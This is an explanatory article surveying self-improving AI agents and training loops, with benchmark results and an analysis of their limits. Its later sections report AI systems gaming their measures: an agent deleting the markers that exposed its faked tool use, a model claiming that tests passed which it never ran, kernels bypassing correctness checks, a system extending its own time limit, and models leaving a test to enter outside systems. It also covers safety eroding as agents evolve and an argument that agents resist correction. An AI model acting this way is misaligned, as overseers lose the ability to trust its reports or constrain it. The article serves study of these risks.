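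The agent could not rewrite much of the system, including the language models' weights, the rule for choosing parents, the process for maintaining the archive, the instructions for the diagnosis, and the benchmark. It could change how it worked on a problem or on its own code, but it had no control over what counted as better or which version became the next parent.

### Using the new scaffold with other models

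The evolved agent's scaffold also worked with other language models on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the agent had learned more than how to work around one model's quirks. With o3-mini, the first agent solved 23.0% of 200 problems and the evolved one solved 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the first agent solved 19.0% and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

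On Polyglot, almost none of the improvement carried over to other models. The scaffold evolved with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Gains of little more than a point are hard to accept as evidence of general improvement, though Zhang and colleagues interpret these results that way too. Both Claude models scored higher with the original scaffold than o3-mini did after 80 rounds, so the changes may mostly have fixed weaknesses that only o3-mini had.

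The researchers also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score and nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%. In a further run, an agent that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one that had practised on all of them. The improvements therefore partly carried over to other programming tasks, but how much depended heavily on which tasks the agent had evolved on.

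### The trouble with SWE-bench Verified

These scores come from 2025 experiments with language models that their makers have long since replaced, and the main benchmark has lost much of its credibility.

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered its 500 problems, supposedly leaving only solvable ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers the audit in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). At least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability and stopped using it. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

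Neither fault can easily explain the rise from 20% to 50% by itself, because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same tests. But the faults do make the absolute scores a bad measure of how well an agent would handle new software. A system that keeps whatever scores higher might also favour edits that help the model recall a fix it saw in training, or that suit the quirks of a faulty test. The Polyglot results are somewhat safer evidence, because Zhang and colleagues consider that benchmark less likely to be in the training data.

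### Different things to edit and different ways to choose

Other designs vary two things: how much of itself the agent can edit, and how the system decides which version to develop.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Robeyns and colleagues built an agent that can edit all of its own code, so the program that makes improvements is no longer separate from the one being improved.

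Gödel Agent, by Yin and colleagues (2024), also uses a single system to solve tasks and modify itself. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, group it with systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper objects that getting better at the tasks Gödel Agent practises on doesn't always make it better at rewriting itself.

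Live-SWE-agent, by Xia and colleagues (2025), starts with little more than a command line and writes itself new tools while working on a bug, so it doesn't need a long search beforehand.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine lets agents edit much the same things as the earlier systems did, but changes how agents are measured. Wang and colleagues noticed that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, while a mediocre one may start a line that keeps improving. They found that the measures guiding Robeyns's and Zhang's earlier systems had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with an agent's long-term improvement, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

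Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole family, dividing the number of problems that the agent and its descendants have solved by the number they have attempted. Suppose agents A and B have two children each, and every agent attempts 60 problems. A solves 30 and its children solve 24 and 21. B solves 24 and its children solve 33 and 36. A has the better score, 50% against 40%, but its family has solved 75 of 180 problems, or 42%, while B's has solved 93, or 52%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore more often choose B as the next parent. With this measure the correlations were 0.63 and 0.78.

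After each step, the system also chooses whether to create another agent or test an existing one on one more problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine would run a new agent through its full set of problems even after nine failures in a row, whereas this system can stop and use the money to create or test other agents. At the end, it picks the agent with the strongest evidence of doing well, so a high score on only a handful of problems counts for less.

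The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50% and 53.33% for the two earlier systems. These percentages are consistent with a set of 60 problems, in which case it solved only two more than the runner-up. The reduction in processor time is more impressive, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half as much. One of its agents, evolved with the smaller GPT-5 mini, also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related benchmark when it ran on GPT-5.

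Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knew the true long-term value of each family could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions and that searching for proofs uses no resources. Their system only estimates that value, so it has none of the Gödel machine's guarantees.

### Gains outside coding

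All of these systems benefit from the overlap between coding and rewriting their own code, so testing whether one is a general problem solver requires a task outside programming.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran that test by removing the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions for the diagnosis. In their version, the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes belong to one program. The second part can rewrite both, and its initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

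One task was to read an AI research paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. Another was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot, which determines the movements that training encourages. The agents practised writing reward functions for making the robot walk forward, and were finally tested on writing one for raising its body as high as possible. The scores are medians over five runs, on problems the agents had not seen during the search.

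| System | Paper decisions | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with instructions that people adapted to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine mostly failed, as one might expect, since its instructions are about fixing software. The hyperagent did at least as well as the version adapted by people, without needing people to adapt it. Its lead was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the agent could replace the human tailoring, but not that it was better at it.

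The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 also looks bigger than it is. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so its score didn't measure how well the language model could judge papers. Judging by figures in one hyperagent's notes, about half of the papers it practised on had been accepted, so guessing would score around 0.5. If so, better judgement accounts for roughly 20 percentage points of the rise, and learning to give answers in the right format accounts for the rest.

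Nobody told the agents to keep those notes, but some wrote a program to track scores and created a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. In one entry, an agent wrote that version 55 judged 63% of the papers correctly but was too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced at 61%. In a later entry, an agent wrote that the next change had gone too far, with 94% of papers accepted and only 52% judged correctly, and set out stricter rules for rejection.

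To test whether such habits are useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 rounds to improve the part that does the grading. The original change-making part produced no improvement, with a median of 0.0, while the evolved ones reached 0.630. Moving only the change-making part worked almost as well, at 0.620, but moving only the task-solving part gave 0.100. This is good evidence that the agents had learned something about making improvements that didn't depend on the subject.

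The advantage was mainly a head start. When both kinds of agent could keep rewriting all their code for 200 rounds, the evolved ones reached 0.640 and the ones that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved agents' score was only 0.010 higher than the 0.630 their frozen counterparts reached in 50 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder as scores rise, and the language model never changed, so a plateau isn't surprising. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The agents also could not change the evaluator, the task data or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

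Programs that started from a good human design had less room to improve. One run spent 200 rounds improving an existing program for grading mathematics. On the full benchmark, the program's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, and its average error fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175. The large relative gains in this field mostly come from agents that were deliberately simple at the start.

Newer work has mostly stayed close to programming. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is also about coding agents. Yu and colleagues use a pair of agents, much like a hyperagent, to design optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. They report better results than the leading human-designed algorithms on three kinds of problem, but the agents still work by editing code.

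Even the paper decisions and the mathematics grades came with an answer key, so a computer could check thousands of attempts. Self-rewriting has therefore spread beyond software, but only to other tasks that a computer can score quickly.

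## From an agent's code to the model itself

The agents described so far rewrote their scaffolds but left the language model's weights alone. A better scaffold can give the model better tools and stop it from repeating the same steps without progress. It helps much less when the model has everything it needs and still gives a poor answer. To fix that, a system has to change how the model is trained, and testing such a change costs more, takes longer and gives a less certain result than testing a change to the scaffold.

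### Where a better scaffold stops helping

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this limit using travel planning ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). An agent had to look up flights, hotels and attractions and write a plan for a multi-day trip, and a program scored the plan against fixed constraints. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with about four billion weights. Over 13 rounds, a second model studied the agent's failures and proposed edits to the scaffold, and the loop kept the edits that improved test results.

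On tasks that had played no part in choosing the edits, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.30, mainly because the agent finished more often. The original agent tended to repeat the same search or run out of steps, and it returned a plan for only 55% of these tasks. The final agent returned one for 90%. Since a missing plan scores zero, the overall score is a simple product:

score = share of tasks with a plan × average quality of those plans

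On the tasks that guided the edits, the original agent returned a plan 59% of the time, and those plans had an average quality of 0.266, which gives a score of 0.157. Returning a plan every time would have raised the score only to 0.266 unless the plans also got better, and there is little sign that they did. On tasks that both the bare model and the final agent finished, quality differed by only 0.011.

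The researchers then trained the model on records of the improved agent's best runs. The trained model scored 0.29 on the unseen tasks with the original scaffold, about the same as the untrained model with the new scaffold, and 0.38 with the new scaffold. For a model with nine billion weights, training alone did as well as training combined with the new scaffold. It also cut the share of runs that failed only because of a poor plan from about a quarter to one in twenty.

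The scaffold may not have reached its limit. The model proposing the edits received many figures about loops and blocked steps but no summary of why plans lost marks, which left it little information for improving them. Both agents also used small models, and larger ones might fail differently. On a second benchmark, for website use, the gain came from showing the model two pages of history instead of one, and training added nothing further. Some improvements apparently require changing the scaffold.

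### Why changes to training are harder to test

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) compare experiments on a model with about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, with experiments on one with 30 billion. The small model trains in minutes on one processor, while the large one needs a cluster and takes hours or days at best to give feedback. They estimate that an experiment costs roughly a thousand times as much at the larger size.

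Noise makes this worse, because two training runs with the same recipe produce slightly different models. Suppose chance typically moves the score by one point between runs, and a new recipe brings a real gain of half a point. Distinguishing that gain from luck would take roughly 32 runs of each recipe. All 64 runs would occupy a cluster for less than five and a half hours if each took five minutes, but for more than a year if each took a week.

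A quick preliminary test can still catch gross errors. In one example from *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a four-billion-weight model to answer multiple-choice science questions. The first version scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it copied the instructions instead of answering, so the agent changed the format of the training data. The final version got 30.1% right, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Guessing would get about 25%, so the model had probably learned something, but a test this imprecise could not reliably detect a further gain of a point or two.

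### Making the training code faster

The narrowest change to training is to make the same calculations run faster. A program can time the new code and check that its output is still correct, so this work avoids most of the noise.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Shi and colleagues credit it with a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, among other results. Google DeepMind also applied it to a kernel used in training its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. People chose the kernel and made speed the objective. In 2025 the company reported that the kernel ran 23% faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

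AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so its work could eventually help produce a better version of the models it runs on. That loop takes months, however, and people train the new Gemini and decide whether AlphaEvolve will use it. A faster kernel makes training cheaper, but it doesn't make the resulting model more capable unless the company spends the savings on more training.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar task that the company uses to test each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. It can rewrite the code in any way, but people set the goal and the checks beforehand. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours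 to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

The 52-fold speed-up doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster, because, as the company warns, its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers had presumably already removed most of the waste from Gemini's training code, which would explain why AlphaEvolve's gain was so much smaller. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they all faced the same task. Claude got much better at this kind of engineering within a year, but the improvement didn't come from a self-improvement loop. Each new Claude model started from the original code, and the small model that the code trains had no part in the next attempt.

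### Changing what the model learns

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a loop in which a coding agent tries to improve a small language model and speed up its training. The agent edits the training program, runs it for five minutes and measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen. If the result improves, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent can change the model's internal structure and the training settings, while a person writes the agent's instructions and chooses the measure.

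Karpathy reported that about two days of this produced some 20 useful changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model to GPT-2's level by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In an article carried by Mint, the computer scientist John Thickstun described efforts of this kind as bringing minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The gains accumulated because each round started from the improved training code. But the agent always ran on a separate commercial model, and the small model it was improving would have been far too weak to replace that one.

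A-Evolve-Training applied the same idea to a model large enough to be useful. The Amazon researchers entered it in a public competition to train NVIDIA's 30-billion-weight Nemotron model to solve logic puzzles. In each round, eight coding agents started with identical copies of a training setup prepared by people. One reran the baseline to measure random variation in the results, and each of the others tried a different kind of change to the data or the training recipe. Another agent then read a summary of their results and rewrote the search policy, a document listing what the next eight agents should try and avoid.

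| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked 8th of roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human submission scored 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply by training on equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's main weakness, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The policy for the fourth round therefore stopped rewarding a higher internal score and favoured changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

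Shi and colleagues consider this reversal more important than the ranking because the system changed what it counted as evidence. They have a point, but people had supplied much of the idea, since the system's fixed rules already required it to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them. The evidence that the new policy worked is also limited. It comes from one campaign with a final gain of 0.01, on a leaderboard that the system had been consulting during the campaign.

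Coding agents, not the improved Nemotron, ran each round of research, and every round started from the same original model and code. Only the policy carried over. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls recursion "structural" if an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and "effective" if it also leads to better successors for a comparable budget. The recursion here was structural because the rewritten policy controlled the fourth round. To show that it was also effective, the researchers would have had to run that round under the old policy as well.

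*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better procedure for making improvements. Only 4 had compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

### A trial of open-ended research

Training a model to score higher in a competition is a well-defined problem, but research often begins with only a question, and someone has to work out which experiments would answer it.

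In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which several Claude agents worked on an AI safety question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained on a weak model's answers may learn the mistakes in them. The trial measured how much of the resulting loss in performance a better method could recover. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model scored 80 after training on correct answers, a method that brought the strong model to 70 using the weak model's answers would recover 50% of the gap.

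Two human researchers recovered about 23% in around a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%. However, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, compared with perhaps 80 for two people in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, which gave the agents a number to improve.

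### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, divides the path to full self-improvement into five levels. The outline below follows CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The placement of the cases is a rough judgement based on that outline.

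| Level | What the AI does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvement procedures that people designed | AlphaEvolve's work on the kernel |
| 2 | Chooses how to make the improvement | Anthropic's training-code test, autoresearch, A-Evolve-Training, Anthropic's supervision trial |
| 3 and 4 | Determines what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after it goes into use | None fully |
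| 5 | Keeps refining the methods used to improve AI | None |

Even level 2 is a generous rating, because it describes a system that chooses how to upgrade itself, and in these cases one AI chose how to upgrade another. The paper also requires improvements to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems. Autoresearch passes on better training code and A-Evolve-Training passes on a better policy, but the improved model doesn't become the next researcher in either case.

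A-Evolve-Training is the hardest to assign to a level. Its agents built practice data for the model's weak areas, which resembles level 3, and it revised its own search policy, which resembles level 5. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which has a separate scheme for robots, counts a change to the improvement mechanism only if later rounds retain it. A-Evolve-Training's campaign had only one round left after the policy changed.

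A single level for a whole system may also hide differences between its abilities. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and search, rates AI's autonomy in eleven parts of the team's work on a different five-point scale. Running experiments and putting models into use got a 4, which means that AI worked independently towards goals set by people. Designing the model's structure and its learning algorithm got a 2. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own process, but a system that is excellent at running experiments and poor at inventing algorithms doesn't fit neatly on any one level.

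### Who decides what to improve

A common objection is that people still make the most important decisions. Yang, an expert quoted by Der Spiegel (2026), says a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would figure out the smaller tasks itself. Today people choose which part of the code the AI should improve. They also have to check the results, because the AI still too often invents something that doesn't work.

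The cases above support this, since people chose the kernel, the puzzle competition, the research question and every measure of success. Building a whole new model also involves jobs that none of these systems attempted. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the computer scientist Peter Bentley goes further and calls the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The hardware requirement seems too strict, since an AI system could design and train its successor on its own using chips that people made. Testing is the more serious problem, especially for abilities that no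 benchmark measures well.

Anthropic offers the best reply to the objection about human judgement. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design used in today's leading models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. If so, AI could do most of the work of building a better model even if people kept choosing the direction. Anthropic adds that choosing well may be just another ability that models lack at first and later acquire.

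To look for signs of this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

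However, people had chosen badly in all of these cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That result makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured other Claude models. It also means that a laboratory that always followed Claude's advice would often replace a good decision with a worse one, so it would need a way to tell which decisions to hand over.

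Anthropic's reply therefore makes a good case that AI can take over more of the work, but a weaker case that it can do so without human judgement. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, expects responsibility to pass to AI gradually. She told Live Science that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

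## Unintended ways of raising the score

A self-rewriting agent that keeps whichever changes test better is selecting for a higher score, which is only a proxy for what its designers want, such as software that works. The two usually rise together, but a rewrite can also raise the score without accomplishing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If rewrites are judged only by their scores, that rewrite will be kept like any other. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

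### How selection favours a rare fault

Suppose a system tries 80 rewrites, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in each of its main runs, and each has a 1% chance of containing an exploit that the evaluator misses. If the rewrites are independent, the chance that at least one contains an exploit is:

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

Now suppose that the best version without an exploit solves 40% of the test problems, while any version with one appears to solve 90%. Whenever a rewrite contains an exploit, the system will report an exploiting version as its best. Although one rewrite in a hundred contains an exploit, 55% of runs end with one in the winning agent.

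The exploit also spreads during the run. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents, an agent that scores 90% is 3.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 40% and has the same number of children. The higher-scoring agent's children inherit the exploit, and a later rewrite that removed it would lower the score.

Better checking helps, but a longer search can cancel the benefit. If a new check catches nine exploits out of ten, the chance of an undetected exploit falls to 0.1% per rewrite. The chance of at least one falls to about 8% over 80 rewrites, but is back to 55% over 800.

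The 1% figure is made up, and real rewrites are not independent, since each builds on earlier ones. An agent that can read the scoring code might find exploits far more often. An exploit that adds only a point or two might raise the score less than a real improvement would. The example shows only that a fault can be rare among all rewrites but common among the highest-scoring ones.

### Useful surprises

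The same kind of search also produces results that designers welcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them, and some of the surprises were discoveries. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that some players thought its human operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now study it. A discovery can at first look as strange as an exploit, so strangeness alone is not a reason to discard a result.

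EURISKO, an early self-rewriting program, produced both. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built it to work with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try a more general version of it". EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so it could revise them too.

In 1981, Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for Traveller, a war game in which each player has a budget of a trillion credits. He gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as acceleration and armour, and it ran about 10,000 simulated battles. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), most human players built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

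The fleet won the national tournament, and most opponents surrendered within minutes. Lenat won again the following year, after the organisers changed the rules. The tournament was a good check because the human opponents had no connection with EURISKO's simulations. But it doesn't show what EURISKO could have done alone, because Lenat read its results every morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%.

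EURISKO also found an improvement in its own programming language. It put a quick test for whether two things are equal in front of a slower, more general one, and the combination ran faster. This surprised Lenat, and the slower test turned out to have a bug, which was then fixed. Such successes were rare, and most of the changes EURISKO made to its own code were useless or broke something.

*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a more recent system that proposes research ideas and writes the code to test them. The system produced 19 potential discoveries, 6 of which met minimum standards of soundness and novelty when outside reviewers assessed them and the researchers checked the code. The researchers found that the code sometimes carried out a much simpler procedure than planned, such as choosing actions at random. Anyone who read only the write-up could have mistaken such a result for a discovery.

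### Gaming the measure

EURISKO gave each concept and heuristic a number for its worth, up to about 1,000. It also recorded which heuristic had created each new concept, so that it could reward heuristics that led to valuable ideas. During one run, Lenat noticed that a new heuristic's worth kept rising, but he found that the heuristic did nothing useful. According to Johnson, it looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator.

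This is one documented heuristic and doesn't show how often the problem occurred, but Lenat found the general problem hard to prevent. The heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output without running anything when it was given a very long record of earlier work. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for a separate 150 rounds to test whether it could rewrite its agents to stop this.

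The researchers tested each agent on three problems and averaged its scores. On each problem, an agent earned one point if it showed no invented tool use, and a second if it also used real tools throughout. The agent's program added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the language model's ordinary text meant that the model was imitating tool use. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the detection code from them.

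One agent scored 1.67, consistent with full marks on two problems and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting claims of tool use from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged this a real but partial solution.

Another agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. The recorded code change shows that it had removed the markers the detection code looked for in the log, so the model could keep inventing tool use without being detected. A system that selected agents by score alone would have ranked this agent above the one that had partly solved the problem.

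Zhang and colleagues describe this one case in detail but don't give an overall rate of such gaming. They report that it was more frequent when they left the detection code visible, which suggests that hiding the evaluator helps. However, the perfect score came from a run in which they had hidden it.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a similar problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, which speeds up kernels, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's training. It searched much as self-rewriting systems do, by producing many versions and keeping the fast ones that passed a correctness check, but it did not rewrite itself. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that someone outside the company examined the kernels and found that some had bypassed the correctness check.

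According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders failed to verify the claimed speed-ups. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code "in a number of cases", said it had found other exploits, and made the evaluation stricter. The company's testing had not caught the problem before the announcement.

Evaluators that are themselves language models can also be misled by the work they grade, which matters for tasks without an answer key. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system meant to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of skills. One model writes the puzzles, and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that claimed its simple code required advanced skills. The second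 model copied these claims into its labels, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

### Changing the limits of the task

In the cases above, the score measured the result poorly. Sometimes the score measures the right thing, but the system raises it by doing something outside the task people intended.

In one example, researchers were training agents to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and the rewards were rising as they had hoped. They then saw that the units were running out of the area that the agents controlled, and the game's built-in computer player was taking over and fighting the battle for them. Winning was the right objective, but the researchers had not thought to require that the agents do the fighting. They changed how the game handled the boundary.

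*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a Sakana system that proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Each experiment had a time limit. When an experiment ran too long, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In the case Dharna and colleagues recount, it raised the limit from two hours to four. The edit was visible in the code, and the researchers did not report how often this happened.

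The system probably raised the limit because that is a common fix for a timeout error, and a programmer whose job stopped with the same message may well do so too. Its other behaviour also suggests this explanation rather than an attempt to escape control. An independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), found that it failed to carry out 5 of 12 ideas because of coding errors, often cycling through faulty versions of the same code. In another experiment, it was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one every time and didn't detect the error.

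The edit still matters, whatever caused it. The limit was there to restrict computing time, and the system could change it because it was in code that the system was allowed to edit. *The AI Scientist* also suggests having the system do research on its own code, in which case an edit like this could carry over into later versions.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal evaluations had gone beyond the limits of the test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Margin of Safety #63*, Park and Shih (2026) interpret this as a search for the test answers.

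### Gradual loss of safe behaviour

A rewrite can also do harm without any exploit. If the evaluator measures only coding ability, a version can lose another property people care about, such as refusing to write malicious software, and still score well. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended change "misevolution". They measured the safety of agents that had changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

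A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies from its past attempts, without any change to its weights. Researchers then asked it to write harmful code while it had access to those notes. A second system started with a single step that answered coding questions and searched over 20 rounds for a workflow that scored better. The researchers sent it harmful requests before and after the search. They also tried a simple remedy for each system, instructing the first to treat its memories as reference material and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

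| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The strategies came from repairing ordinary software, and nobody had tried to make the agent less safe. Its score on software problems would not have revealed the change. The drop in refusals somewhat overstates the practical harm, because about a quarter of the requests after the change led to neither a refusal nor working harmful code. But the share that led to working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, which is a large increase.

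The new workflow generated three answers independently and combined them, favouring the most detailed. This is sensible for ordinary coding questions, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

Retraining eroded safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks, and all of them had become less safe, even when the practice data contained nothing harmful. When they repeated one of these procedures for 200 training steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined steadily. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

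In agents with memory, the change could be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed at about round 60. This is close to gaming the measure, since the customer's rating acted as the score.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which actions that had earned good feedback before were wrong for the new request. In one, a medical assistant that had learned to be reassuring suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Across seven language models, agents with these memories gave an unsafe response 71.8% of the time on average, compared with 0% without them. Telling the agents not to treat memories as rules reduced the rate to 51.4%. The cases were designed to bring out the problem,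 so 71.8% is not a good estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

In 25 cases testing tool use, an agent first did a harmless task in which it might make a tool, then got a similar task with a hidden security risk. For example, it might write a program to unpack files and later use it on a file designed to overwrite part of the system. Eight language models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In roughly half of the unsafe cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These results show that agents often reuse tools without checking them, but they are harder to interpret as drift because they don't show that the agents became less careful over time.

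### Whether a far more capable system would do worse

None of these systems came close to building its own successor. Whether they tell us anything about one that could is disputed.

The case for serious concern usually rests on instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any other aim. Steve Omohundro's argument that a clever machine would keep its goal is one instance. The general argument goes like this:

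1. An agent with almost any long-term goal can achieve more of it with additional time, money and computing power, and less if people switch it off or correct it.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will recognise this.
3. It will therefore try to gain resources and avoid correction, unless something in its goal or its surroundings makes that a bad idea.

On this view, a time limit or a safety test is an obstacle, and a more capable agent will find better ways around it. The argument seems plausible for an agent that plans far ahead and optimizes only for the result. But the cases above are weak evidence for it, because none shows a system pursuing resources as part of a longer plan. EURISKO's heuristic had no plan, the agent that removed the markers took only two edits to do so, and The AI Scientist's change looks like a routine response to an error message.

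These experiments are better evidence for a different worry, which doesn't depend on planning. If versions that use more computing time score higher, a system that selects by score will favour them, even if no version represents computing time as valuable. It will also favour a version whose code happens to interfere with a check, if that raises its score. Over many rounds, selection could produce some of the behaviour that the instrumental argument predicts. This is an inference from how selection works, and the experiments don't test it.

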